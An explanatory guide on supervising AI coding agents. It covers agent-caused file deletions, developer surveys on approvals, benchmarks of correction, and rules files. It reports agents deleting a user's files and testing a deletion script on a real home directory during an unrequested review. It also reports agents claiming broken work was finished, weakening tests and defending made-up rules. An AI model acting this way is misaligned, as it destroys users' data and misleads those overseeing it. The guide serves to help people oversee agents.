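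A permission prompt might not have saved the files either. The prompt would have been for a script that cleaned up the mirror, which was part of the job. To see the danger, he would have had to read the script and remember the junctions. An automated check without access to tool output would also have had no information about the junctions unless they appeared in a message or command. A sandbox would have protected the files only if it made the live folders read-only.

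### Careless user or weak defaults

Most Reddit users who responded to the post blamed the developer. According to TechRadar, they called it "a major skill issue" to run an agent on 48,000 files with no remote copy. Keeping a remote copy is sound advice, because it would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

The anonymous blogger claudenews (2026) accepts that advice in *When an AI agent gets filesystem access* but puts more of the blame on the product. Many developers wouldn't think of junctions unless they had already had trouble with them. The blogger argues that a coding agent should refuse to touch folders that lead outside its workspace unless the user has explicitly allowed it.

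The missing backup explains why the developer couldn't recover the files, but not why the agent deleted them. The argument for better defaults is stronger on that point, though such a default is harder to build than the blog post suggests. The deletion happened inside a script, and a harness that inspects a command before it runs can't reliably tell which files the script will affect. The operating system can block the deletion as it happens, so the safer default would be a sandbox that is on from the start, though this requires configuration work.

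It's reasonable to expect a professional programmer to keep remote copies, but less reasonable to expect it of a mortgage seller. Zac thinks the tool should come with such protection. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to him that auto mode would almost certainly have blocked the command. Zac had some warning, because the option he used to turn the checks off has "dangerously" in its name, but nobody seems to have warned Craig about the junctions.

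### The home directory

Sebastien Guillemot, the developer in the other case, ran many agents, which left large amounts of junk in /tmp, a shared folder for temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and delete it when the agent finished. Fable proposed extra code to check whether an agent was still running, and Guillemot told it the result was too complicated.

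Fable then began a safety review that Guillemot hadn't requested. The harness flagged the work as risky and switched models, first to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, using Guillemot's real home directory as an example.

Tom's Hardware reports that the guard correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but the test's clean-up step then deleted it because both steps used the same variable name. In a simplified version, the test sets "target" to the home directory, confirms that the guard rejects it, and then deletes "target", which was supposed to point to a scratch folder by then. Guillemot gave a different cause in his own post, writing that the sandbox the agent was building didn't work (screenshot shared by Campbell, 2026). Dagens PS's *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* also reports that the guard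 failed.

Guillemot had asked for a way to clean up temporary files. The agent seems to have believed the test was harmless, because a working guard would refuse the deletion and the clean-up would only touch test files. Guillemot presumably assumed that an agent writing a deletion script would not try it on his real files. He had also chosen one model and ended up with another, so his knowledge of Fable was a poor guide to what would happen next.

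He lost 700 gigabytes, including a week's work, but recovered most of it from Git, session logs and other records. Tom's Hardware suggests the switch to a weaker model probably contributed. It might have, but one accident can't show that Fable would have noticed the error. Whichever account is right, a test on a dummy folder would have been safe. A sandbox that let the agent write only to its project and /tmp would also have prevented the loss, since the home directory was outside both.

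### When developers step in

Deletions like these are dramatic, but developers usually step in for other reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, published in November 2026, surveyed 203 developers and asked why they intervene during a run:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
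| It changed more than requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The last two percentages may be lower because these events are rarer, or because developers don't notice them in time.

The survey also asked when agents should pause and check in. Sixty-five per cent of developers wanted this before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it when instructions were ambiguous. Developers tended to want check-ins that matched the problems they had met. Among those who had stepped in because agents exceeded their budget of time or money, 63 per cent wanted a check-in when a run used more time or text than expected, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Among those who had stepped in because agents made changes beyond the request, 59 per cent wanted a check-in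 when the agent departed from its plan, compared with 34 per cent of the others.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. Across the whole sample, 21 per cent often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, and 36 per cent often approved access to the internet or connected tools without it.

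Approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible, and the researchers treat it as a habit, not a mistake. They also relied on self-reports. Still, developers who gave agents more freedom didn't compensate with more safeguards. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of those who hadn't). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

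Developers can review a code change line by line after it is made, but they have to predict an action's effects before approving it, often in the middle of other work, and the action may leave nothing in the code to review. Developers who inspected diffs (lists of the lines that changed) were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without checking them, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt that listed the folders a script would delete from might do the same, although the survey didn't test this.

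Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced developers supervise differently from beginners. According to Blockchain News, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces Anthropic's main findings, describes users moving from reviewing each action to intervening only when needed.

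This may reflect growing skill, but there are other explanations. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, adds that approving each action was the default at the time, so some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences.

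Watching is practical for most runs, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the data. It is much harder for the longest runs, which exceed 45 minutes. Interrupting works best against mistakes that build up gradually, such as a misunderstood task. A developer who sees the agent building infinite scroll by mistake can stop it after two edits, but by the time she notices a mass deletion, her files may already be gone.

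Professional developers look more careful when researchers observe them at work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each as they worked with agents on tasks they chose themselves. The 11 who were building new features all controlled the design by writing the plan themselves or revising the agent's. Nine developers working within their expertise reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output closely. Two of the three refused to let agents install new dependencies.

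The developers knew researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful, and they used agents from 2025. The findings are still compatible with the survey, because most of the care Huang and colleagues describe went into plans and code, and a developer can review every changed line but still approve a command she hasn't read.

### How an unchecked step becomes a claim of success

When the run ends, the developer usually reads the agent's report first. Inaccurate self-reports made up more than a fifth of the mismatches in the session logs, and 41 per cent of surveyed developers often saw agents claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

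An agent can report that untested work is working without any intent to deceive. Suppose its plan for the orders page includes keeping a search filter when the user moves to page 2. The agent edits the code, and the editing tool reports that it saved the file. That message is evidence that the new text is on the disk, but not that the filter works. The agent marks the item as done anyway. Twenty tool calls later, every item on the list in its context is marked as done, and the agent is likely to summarize the list as "everything is working". To avoid this mistake, it would have to notice that it never tested the filter.

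Other results can lose their uncertainty in the same way. A test run may finish without an error because it skipped the relevant tests. If the harness summarises a long session, "edited but not tested" can become "edited". This explanation follows from how the loop works, and it fits the false report in the session logs that all ten items worked.

Agents also report failures accurately. After the mass deletion, the agent told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." This was correct, but the files were already gone.

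How much a success report should reassure the developer depends on how often the agent would write the same report about broken work. In terms of odds:

odds that it works, after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if it works) / P(evidence if it doesn't)

Suppose agents complete this kind of task correctly 70 per cent of the time. The other percentages in this table are also invented, to show how the calculation goes:

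| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the work is right | If the work is wrong | Chance that the work is right, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success | 98% | 80% | 74% |
| Tests that the agent wrote pass | 95% | 70% | 76% |
| Tests that someone else wrote pass | 95% | 20% | 92% |
| The developer uses the feature and it works | 98% | 10% | 96% |

The agent's report barely changes the odds, because the agent would probably report success either way. Tests that the agent wrote add little more in this example, because they may repeat the misreading in the code. The values in the last column can't simply be combined, since two checks may miss the same fault.

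### Checks that don't rely on the agent's report

Opening the orders page is the quickest useful check. It would reveal the infinite scroll even if the agent's report called the feature "pagination" and every test passed. The developer could also set a filter and move to page 2, and time how long the page takes to load. But using a feature mostly tests the cases she thinks to try, so running a new payment retry once would probably not reveal a double charge.

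The diff shows what else changed. In this example, she would see the six edited files and the new library without understanding all the code. She should also look for changes to existing tests, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it. Reading all the code is harder. In the survey, 55 per cent of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, 51 per cent found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A small change is therefore easier to check as well as to undo.

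A diff also doesn't show commands that changed something outside the repository, such as a database or a cloud service. The developer needs the record of tool calls to find those commands, but only 20 per cent of those surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Tests that the agent didn't write can catch damage to features the developer wouldn't think to check. If the project already has tests for the customer list, running them will show whether the agent broke it while tidying up shared code. They are less likely to catch infinite scroll, because nobody wrote them to check for page links. To catch that, she can turn her example of 95 orders on five pages into a test before the run begins. If she keeps the test outside the folders the agent can edit, the agent can't change it to match the code.

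In the survey, 63 per cent of developers compared the agent's output with the requirements and 56 per cent inspected diffs, but only 38 per cent relied on automated tests.

### Asking the agent to check its own work

A developer can also tell the agent to verify its work before it reports back. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) studied how such requests relate to what developers do themselves. The researchers watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application for golf competitions, in sessions of up to two hours and 15 minutes. They categorized each developer's prompts and screen activity, counted how many of 136 automated tests the code passed, and asked the developers to explain what they had built.

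The researchers divided the developers into four groups by test results and understanding. Two of the groups contained only one person:

| Developers | Tests passed, out of 136 | Understanding, out of 14 | Notable habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 104.5 on average | 10.8 on average | Checked the running application more than the other groups |
| One | 112 | 0 | Asked the agent to verify its work in 29.5% of prompts |
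| One | 31 | 10 | Asked for verification in 6.5% of prompts and tested most on the command line |
| Four | 43.5 on average | 8.5 on average | Asked for verification in 20.0% of prompts and reviewed the agent's output most |

The two groups that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running command-line tests themselves. They may have treated the agent's check as a substitute for their own, or developers whose code kept failing may have had more reason to ask for help. With ten people, the study can't separate these explanations, and Qiao and colleagues don't generalise beyond their sample. The four developers in the bottom row also read a good deal of the agent's output, so they still did some checking themselves.

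The developer who scored zero for understanding passed more tests than most of the others, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Delegating the checks produced code that passed, but the researchers had supplied the tests, and nobody could start the next task until the current one passed. On an ordinary project, a developer who leaves the checking to the agent may have no independent standard to check the code against. She may also struggle later to fix or extend code she can't explain.

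The successful developers who understood their code spent just 1.5 per cent of the session on the source files and about a quarter of it watching the agent work. This suggests that a developer can understand a change without reading every line, although the researchers graded explanations for only the first two tasks.

Asking the agent to check its work is still worthwhile if the request produces evidence the developer can inspect. A request to "make sure it works" may produce only another self-report. If she instead writes "run the existing order tests without changing them", the harness records the command and its output, and she can read both.

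## Correcting the agent during a session

The developer opens the finished orders page and finds infinite scroll. She objects, the agent changes the code, and she checks the page again. About nine in ten of the resolutions visible in the session logs came after pushback like this.

In this loop, the agent learns about requirements indirectly. The developer sees a consequence, such as a list with no page 2, revises her own idea of what the task needs, and writes a message based on it. The agent then revises its inferred requirements to fit the message. If neither of them thought of a requirement at the start and the agent doesn't find it in the project, the agent learns of it only after building something that visibly violates it.

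Both the developer and the agent can draw the wrong conclusion during a correction. If she writes "I can't get to page 12", the agent may conclude that she wants to jump ahead, and add a search box above the infinite scroll. If the page is slow because of the server code, she may blame the new library, and an agent that believes her will remove the library and leave the page slow. When a fix works, she may credit the words "think carefully" in her last message, although any complaint might have worked.

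### Four rounds of feedback

TiGanEval, the benchmark with incomplete instructions, lets an agent submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, a program picks the most important requirement that the work breaks. It gives the simulated user a description of the resulting problem, such as a customer who paid twice, but not the requirement itself. The simulated user then writes the agent a new message.

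Liu and colleagues give the full results for Marek's nightly check of server settings, which has five requirements:

| Model | Met at 1st submission | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Marek first told Luna that one continuing problem had several open entries in his records. Luna changed how the program identifies a problem, which met two requirements at once. Luna broke four requirements at the start and could receive only three reports, so it had to work out at least one requirement that nobody mentioned. Sol removed the symptom that Marek reported, but another symptom of the same requirement appeared at the next review. Sol then submitted the same files twice more without changing them.

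The eight strongest models averaged a 15 per cent success rate across all 64 tasks at the first submission and 43 per cent at the fourth, after three complaints. When the instruction stated every requirement, the same models succeeded 74 per cent of the time at their first attempt.

Most of the improvement came from fixing requirements the user had reported. By the next submission, agents had fixed 37.0 to 58.7 per cent of reported requirements, depending on the model, but at most 17.6 per cent of unreported ones. The low figure is partly expected, since the agent had already missed these requirements once and each new message drew its attention to something else.

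Reporting an unmet requirement to the model often didn't work. The models fixed 45 per cent of reported requirements at the next submission and another 15 per cent at the one after, but hadn't fixed the remaining 40 per cent by then. They were usually capable of meeting these requirements, since in 84 per cent of the unfixed cases the same model met the requirement when the original instruction stated it.

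### The reported case and the rule behind it

A user's bug report describes one case, and the agent has to work out the general rule from it. One TiGanEval task involves a program that collects data from several sites through a limited pool of connections. The user reports that a connection doesn't return to the pool after a certain response, which could eventually leave none for the other sites. The full instruction is much broader. It says that the program must close each response exactly once, whether it finishes reading, fails or stops partway. The program must also never read a response after closing it, and must raise an error if something tries to read it a second time.

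An agent can fix only the code path described in a bug report and leave other affected paths broken. If it then writes a test for just the path it fixed, the test passes and the fix looks complete.

Liu and colleagues call narrow repairs the most common failure after a report, but in their audit of failed runs, agents more often defended a rule they had made up or ignored a violation printed in their own test output. Stating the rule should help most with narrow repairs. If the agent is defending a made-up rule, it may work better to ask where the project documents it, and if the agent ignored a violation, to quote the relevant line of test output.

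### Requests that arrive in pieces

Corrections also spread the requirements over many messages, which can itself cause problems. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 paper by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, describes this.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, measured something similar for coding agents. They ran two versions of each of 75 tasks from three benchmarks. In one, the agent received the complete description. In the other, a simulated user opened with a brief overview, inspected the agent's files after each message and added requirements one at a time. They modelled this user on SWE-chat's "expert nitpicker", and used the same checks to grade the agent's work in both versions.

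| Model | Solved, complete request | Solved, request in pieces | Cost per task, complete | Cost per task, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 | $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not available | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 | $6.10 |

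The two best models solved about half as many tasks when the request came in pieces. Their final code addressed more than 90 per cent of the goals on average, so they had mostly found out what the user wanted. But many tasks had 10 to 14 goals, so code that addresses 90 per cent of them can still miss one, and missing one can fail the task.

The researchers also had a model label the causes of 287 failed runs. About a third of the labels were technical mistakes, and another third were "forgotten" requirements, which the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. That label doesn't prove that the agent forgot the requirement, because an agent that decided to skip it would get the same label.

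Part of the drop comes from a flaw in the test, since about 12 per cent of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned. Spreading out the requirements doesn't fully explain the drop either. When a more neutral user gave the requirements in fewer, larger portions, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29.3 per cent of the tasks, a little better but still far below their results with a complete request.

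### What simulated users can show

Other benchmarks use simulated users to measure how well agents respond to correction. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions. Its simulated user has the original developer's goals and a list of the situations in which that developer spoke up, and it stays silent unless one of those situations arises. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a hint of doubt as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 per cent of the tasks with an average correction score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40 per cent with a score of 2.17.

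Across the seven models tested, those that succeeded more often tended to need fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92). Much of this follows from the study's design, because a user who complains about faults will complain more to an agent that makes more of them. Even the best model needed more than one correction per task.

Real developers are also less consistent than most simulated ones. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, studied 20,859 sessions with a company's coding assistant. Only 19.03 per cent of those that changed code opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause. The benchmark's simulated user therefore changes style from turn to turn. It can be clear or vague, and it can suggest the right cause, a wrong one or none. The researchers ran tests after every turn on 72 bug-fixing tasks, which shows how quickly each agent improved:

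| Model | Solved within 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% |

The model that did best on the opening request was not the best after several rounds of feedback. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 14 tasks after one turn, but the final gap between them was only four tasks, which is weak evidence of which is better in the end. In 22 of the tasks, the user raises a second bug after the first, which lowers every model's early results. A developer who chooses a model by its first attempts may therefore not get the one that responds best to her corrections.

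In Asuka-Bench, described by Liu and colleagues, an agent builds a page from a vague request. The benchmark tests the page in a browser, turns the results into comments and gives the agent three rounds to improve it.

Simulated users can sound convincing. In *SWE-Together*, four annotators saw pairs of conversations and tried to identify which one involved the real developer. They chose the simulated one in 46 per cent of 312 judgements, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. But by the benchmark's own measure, the simulated user conveyed only 71 to 74 per cent of what the original developers had asked for. It also can't interrupt a turn, edit a file or look at the screen, so it could not open the orders page and notice the scrolling.

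Results also depend on which model plays the user. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 in that role, Opus 4.8 solved six more tasks out of 75. *SWE-Journey* (2026) adds that existing tests lack coding-specific types of user and are too short.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) checked whether their simulated user objected to the right things. They replayed recorded sessions with agents told either to avoid or to repeat whatever the real user had complained about. The agents that avoided those actions did better 66.3 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The method may still be useful to individual developers. After 16 people replayed their own sessions with different agents, 14 changed their ranking of the agents.

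These benchmarks are therefore better for comparing agents under the same conditions than for predicting how often a developer will get what she wants.

### Developers resolving real issues

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers at Microsoft try to fix open issues in projects they had contributed to, using Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers solved 16 of 29 issues, not counting four others that they dropped for outside reasons.

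| What the developer did | Solved when they did it | Solved when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Split the issue into steps instead of handing it over whole | 83% | 38% |
| Gave the agent their own knowledge of the project | 14 of 22 | 2 of 7 |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 11 of 14 | 5 of 15 |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 10 of 19 | 6 of 10 |

Working in steps took an average of 11.0 messages per issue, compared with 7.0 when developers gave the agent the whole issue at once, but it let them catch a mistake before the agent built on it. When the agent got a whole issue wrong, developers had to understand a large change before they could correct it.

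The study doesn't prove that working in steps caused the success. Developers chose their own method, and those who understood the code better may have found it easier to divide the work. But one participant gave the agent self-contained issues whole and provided more direction on those that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the issues they split up were the harder ones, which would make working in steps look less effective than it was.

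The sample is also small. If sharing project knowledge made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in its favour at least this large about 12 per cent of the time. For writing code by hand, the figure is about 2 per cent, but some developers may have stepped in only to finish an issue that was already nearly solved.

The participants often didn't share what they knew until something went wrong. They included such knowledge in 49 per cent of messages asking for a new change and 65 per cent of messages asking the agent to refine one. Developers can't easily predict which details an agent will need, but one who thinks to say "we don't normally set an upper limit on this version" before the agent starts saves a round of correction.

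Some participants lost confidence because the agent gave in too easily. One said, "If I say that 'your change is wrong', it will revert that change." If an agent agrees with every correction, its agreement isn't evidence that the developer is right. Another participant asked questions instead, such as whether a change had any negative consequences. He solved his issue and learned that the code contained some unnecessary checks. This is a single case with an old model, but asking takes little effort when the developer isn't sure of the cause.

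### Wording the correction

A weak correction for the orders page might be:

> That's not pagination. Fix it.

This tells the agent that its reading was wrong, but not which reading is right. It could replace the scrolling with a "load more" button and leave the new library in place. A stronger version is:

> The page uses infinite scroll. I need numbered links under the table, because the warehouse staff refer to orders by page number. Remove the scrolling code and the library you added for it. With 95 orders and 20 to a page, there should be links 1 to 5, and page 5 should show 15 orders. Open page 5 and tell me what it shows.

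The reason and the example are as useful in a correction as in an opening request. The developer should also say what to remove, because an agent told only what to add may build the links on top of the old code.

Suppose the links now work, but she filters the list to unpaid orders, clicks page 2 and sees every order again. If she writes "the unpaid filter disappears on page 2", the agent may carry over that one filter and nothing else. She can state the rule and use the fault as an example:

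> Moving between pages should keep whatever the user has set on the orders page, including filters, search and sort order. Currently the unpaid filter disappears when I click page 2. Check whether the other settings disappear too before you fix it.

The agent may fix only the example if the correction leaves out the rule. Without the example, it has no failure to reproduce and may decide that the page already complies. The words "on the orders page" matter too, because without them the agent could take the rule as a reason to rewrite the customer list.

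Sometimes the developer won't know the rule. Marek saw duplicate entries but couldn't have said how the program should identify a continuing problem. A developer in that position can still describe what she saw and ask the agent to find out what else the same fault affects.

A developer who has a theory about the cause of a problem should mark it as a guess. UserSWE compared its changeable user with one who was always clear and right about the cause. With the second user, three of four agents finished between 0.23 and 0.38 turns sooner on average, while Kimi K3 took 0.21 turns longer. An accurate diagnosis therefore seems to save a little time, but a confident wrong one can send the agent to the wrong file. "The filter may be missing from the page links, but check" gives the agent the clue and leaves it free to look elsewhere.

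### Repairing, reverting or starting afresh

A repair makes sense for the missing filter, because the page is built the right way and only a detail is wrong. Infinite scroll is a better candidate for reverting, because the agent would have to undo most of its design anyway, and each repair could leave something behind, such as the library or unused code.

Kumar and colleagues found that developers rejected the agent's code after only 10 per cent of its changes, and returned to an earlier point in the conversation in only 15 per cent of issues. One participant complained that the agent didn't recognise its earlier bad code and kept adding more. Another thought it better to revert, or to explain the task in more detail, than to keep asking the agent to fix a wrong approach.

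If the developer committed her work before the run, she can restore the files herself. This is safer than asking the agent to undo its changes, because the agent might miss one. She should then tell the agent that she has restored them, since its context still describes the old attempt.

TiGanEval's results are a rough guide to when to stop repeating a correction. The first attempt fixed 45 per cent of reported requirements. The second fixed another 15 per cent, or 27 per cent of those that remained. Some reports may have come too late in the test for a second attempt, so the real drop in the success rate could be smaller. Still, after two failed corrections of the same fault, a third in similar words is unlikely to work. The developer could instead ask for a smaller step, write that part by hand or begin a new session.

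The best argument for starting a new session comes from comparing complete requests with requests given in pieces. By the end of a long session, a developer knows far more about what she wants, and she can give all of it to a fresh agent in one message, with a clean copy of the project. For GPT-5.5 in SWE-INTERACT, a run with the complete request cost 28 per cent as much as a session where the request came in pieces, so the extra attempt is fairly cheap.

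This evidence is indirect, because none of these benchmarks tested a restart. Their complete requests also contained every requirement, while the developer's new request will contain only those she has noticed. A new agent also has to reread the project and may repeat mistakes the old one had corrected. Continuing makes more sense when the design is sound and the remaining faults are small, while restarting makes more sense when the conversation is full of abandoned designs and instructions she has since changed.

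Before closing the old session, she can ask the agent to list every requirement she gave it. She should check the list against her own messages, because a requirement the agent dropped from the code may also be missing from the list.

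## Making a correction last beyond one session

A developer has the agent replace infinite scroll with numbered links on an orders page. Two weeks later she asks for a page that lists returned goods, and the agent builds infinite scroll again. Her correction was only text in the old session's context. It didn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, so a new session starts with the same defaults.

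Corrected code stays in the project, and an agent may copy it later, but one corrected example can have little influence when the rest of the code follows the old pattern. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested whether agents would adopt a new convention in a service whose six existing endpoints (addresses where a program answers requests) all followed the opposite one. Without guidance, none of 60 runs adopted the new convention. With an example of the new style, 38 of 60 did, and with a written rule, 59 did. The effect of an example also varied by model. For one of the two conventions tested, GPT-6 Sol followed the example in all 15 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A developer who wants a correction to last is therefore better off writing it down as a rule.

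### Four places to keep it

From weakest to strongest, these are the options:

| Where | What puts it into effect | If the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | The agent writes a note, and later sessions load it | Nothing happens |
| Rules file | The developer writes a rule, and the harness loads it every session | Nothing happens |
| Automated test | Someone, or a server, runs the test | The test fails, but the change may still go in |
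| Check in the harness | The harness runs it at a fixed point | The action doesn't go ahead |

Saved memory takes the least effort, but the agent decides what to save. It might write "the orders page uses numbered links", which doesn't help with the returns page. In their position paper on coding agents and their users, Wang and colleagues describe agents' memory as often little more than indexed text files. A saved note therefore probably influences the agent no more than a line in a rules file would, and the developer may never have read the note. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for aligning people and agents, suggests that an agent should tell the user how far a saved preference applies. There seem to be no controlled tests of how well coding agents follow their saved notes.

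The developer controls the wording of a rules file, and her colleagues' agents can read it too, but it has to be a file that the harness loads. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested agents in repositories with policies on AI-written contributions. When nobody pointed the agents to the policy file, they opened it in only 12 of 347 runs.

A test based on the developer's example of 95 orders would fail if a later session removed the page links. She would need a separate test for the returns page, and an agent with access to the tests could weaken them.

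A check in the harness can refuse an action. For example, a hook could reject any commit that adds a library. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) put a filter that uses no language model between agents and a mock service. The filter blocked every forbidden request it received, whether or not the agent had a rules file.

Many rules are too vague for such a check or leave no trace in the code. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of rules files. At most 44 per cent were explicit instructions to do something concrete that would leave evidence in the files the agent changed. "Run the linter", for instance, leaves none. The researchers also had a model write scripts to check the rules. About three in ten of the accepted scripts they inspected were wrong, most often because the script treated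 an example in the rule as a requirement. A developer should try a new check on code that follows the rule and on code that breaks it before relying on it.

### Success and cost

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether rules files help agents complete tasks. They ran four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written a rules file. The table shows the average change from having no file:

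| File | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, popular projects | −0.5% | +2.45 | +20% |
| Written by a model, lesser-known projects | −2% | +3.92 | +23% |
| Written by developers, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | +3.34 | +19% |

None of the changes in success is large enough to rule out chance. On the same tasks, though, agents succeeded more often with the developers' files than with the model-written ones, by a margin that would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

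The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files, which is partly why costs rose. They ran more tests and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most model-written files included an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to what the project doesn't already document.

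That is sensible advice, but these success rates only measure whether the code passes tests. A rule that stops the agent from adding libraries could save the developer a correction every week without helping the agent pass more tests.

The later paper *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that a rules file had no clear effect on success, across 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3 per cent of runs without a rules file and 55.6 per cent with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8 per cent without one and 56.9 per cent with one. In near misses, the agents had usually made an engineering mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, since Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

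The evidence on cost is mixed. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an AGENTS.md file reduced costs by about 20 per cent. One of Khatri's projects suggests how. Its rules file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the whole suite 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67 and finished about 23 per cent sooner. This result covers only five tasks, so it could be due to chance. But it makes sense that a short warning about a time-consuming mistake would be more likely to produce a net saving than a description of the folders.

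### Which rules agents follow

Voria and colleagues could check 2,053 rules against real commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The agents always followed 54.4 per cent of these rules, never followed 37.3 per cent, and sometimes followed the rest. The median rule had only three relevant commits, but among rules with at least five, 86 per cent were still either always or never followed. Seeing an agent follow one rule is therefore weak evidence that it follows the others.

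An agent may also follow a rule because it would have done the same thing anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 25 to 35 rules at a time, spread across the system prompt, rules file, tool descriptions and user messages. The models followed 72.1 to 85.9 per cent of the rules overall, but only 66.1 to 78.6 per cent of those that went against their usual behaviour. A correction nearly always goes against the agent's usual behaviour, because the developer wrote it after the agent did something else. Another model judged most of the results, so the exact percentages are less certain than the gap, which appeared in all 12 models.

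The wording of a rule can matter a great deal. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the rules files of 86 tasks, asking for a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. They wrote it in four styles and counted the sessions in which every function complied:

| Model | Direct ("Add the comment…") | Direct with a reason | Conditional ("If you add…") | Prohibition ("Never add… without") |
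|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Each style was tested with only one sentence, so some of these gaps may come from the sentence's wording rather than its style. Still, the conditional version did worse than both direct ones wherever the style made a clear difference. Including a reason helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt Sonnet 5.

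This makes it harder to turn a failure into a precise rule. *AgentGuard* (2026) proposes a template with a trigger, a forbidden action, any exceptions and a safe alternative. Those are useful things to work out, but a rule that begins with "when" and "do not" resembles the two styles that did worst with Sonnet 5. The developer could put the alternative first:

> Use the page links from the customer list for every long table. Don't add a library for this.

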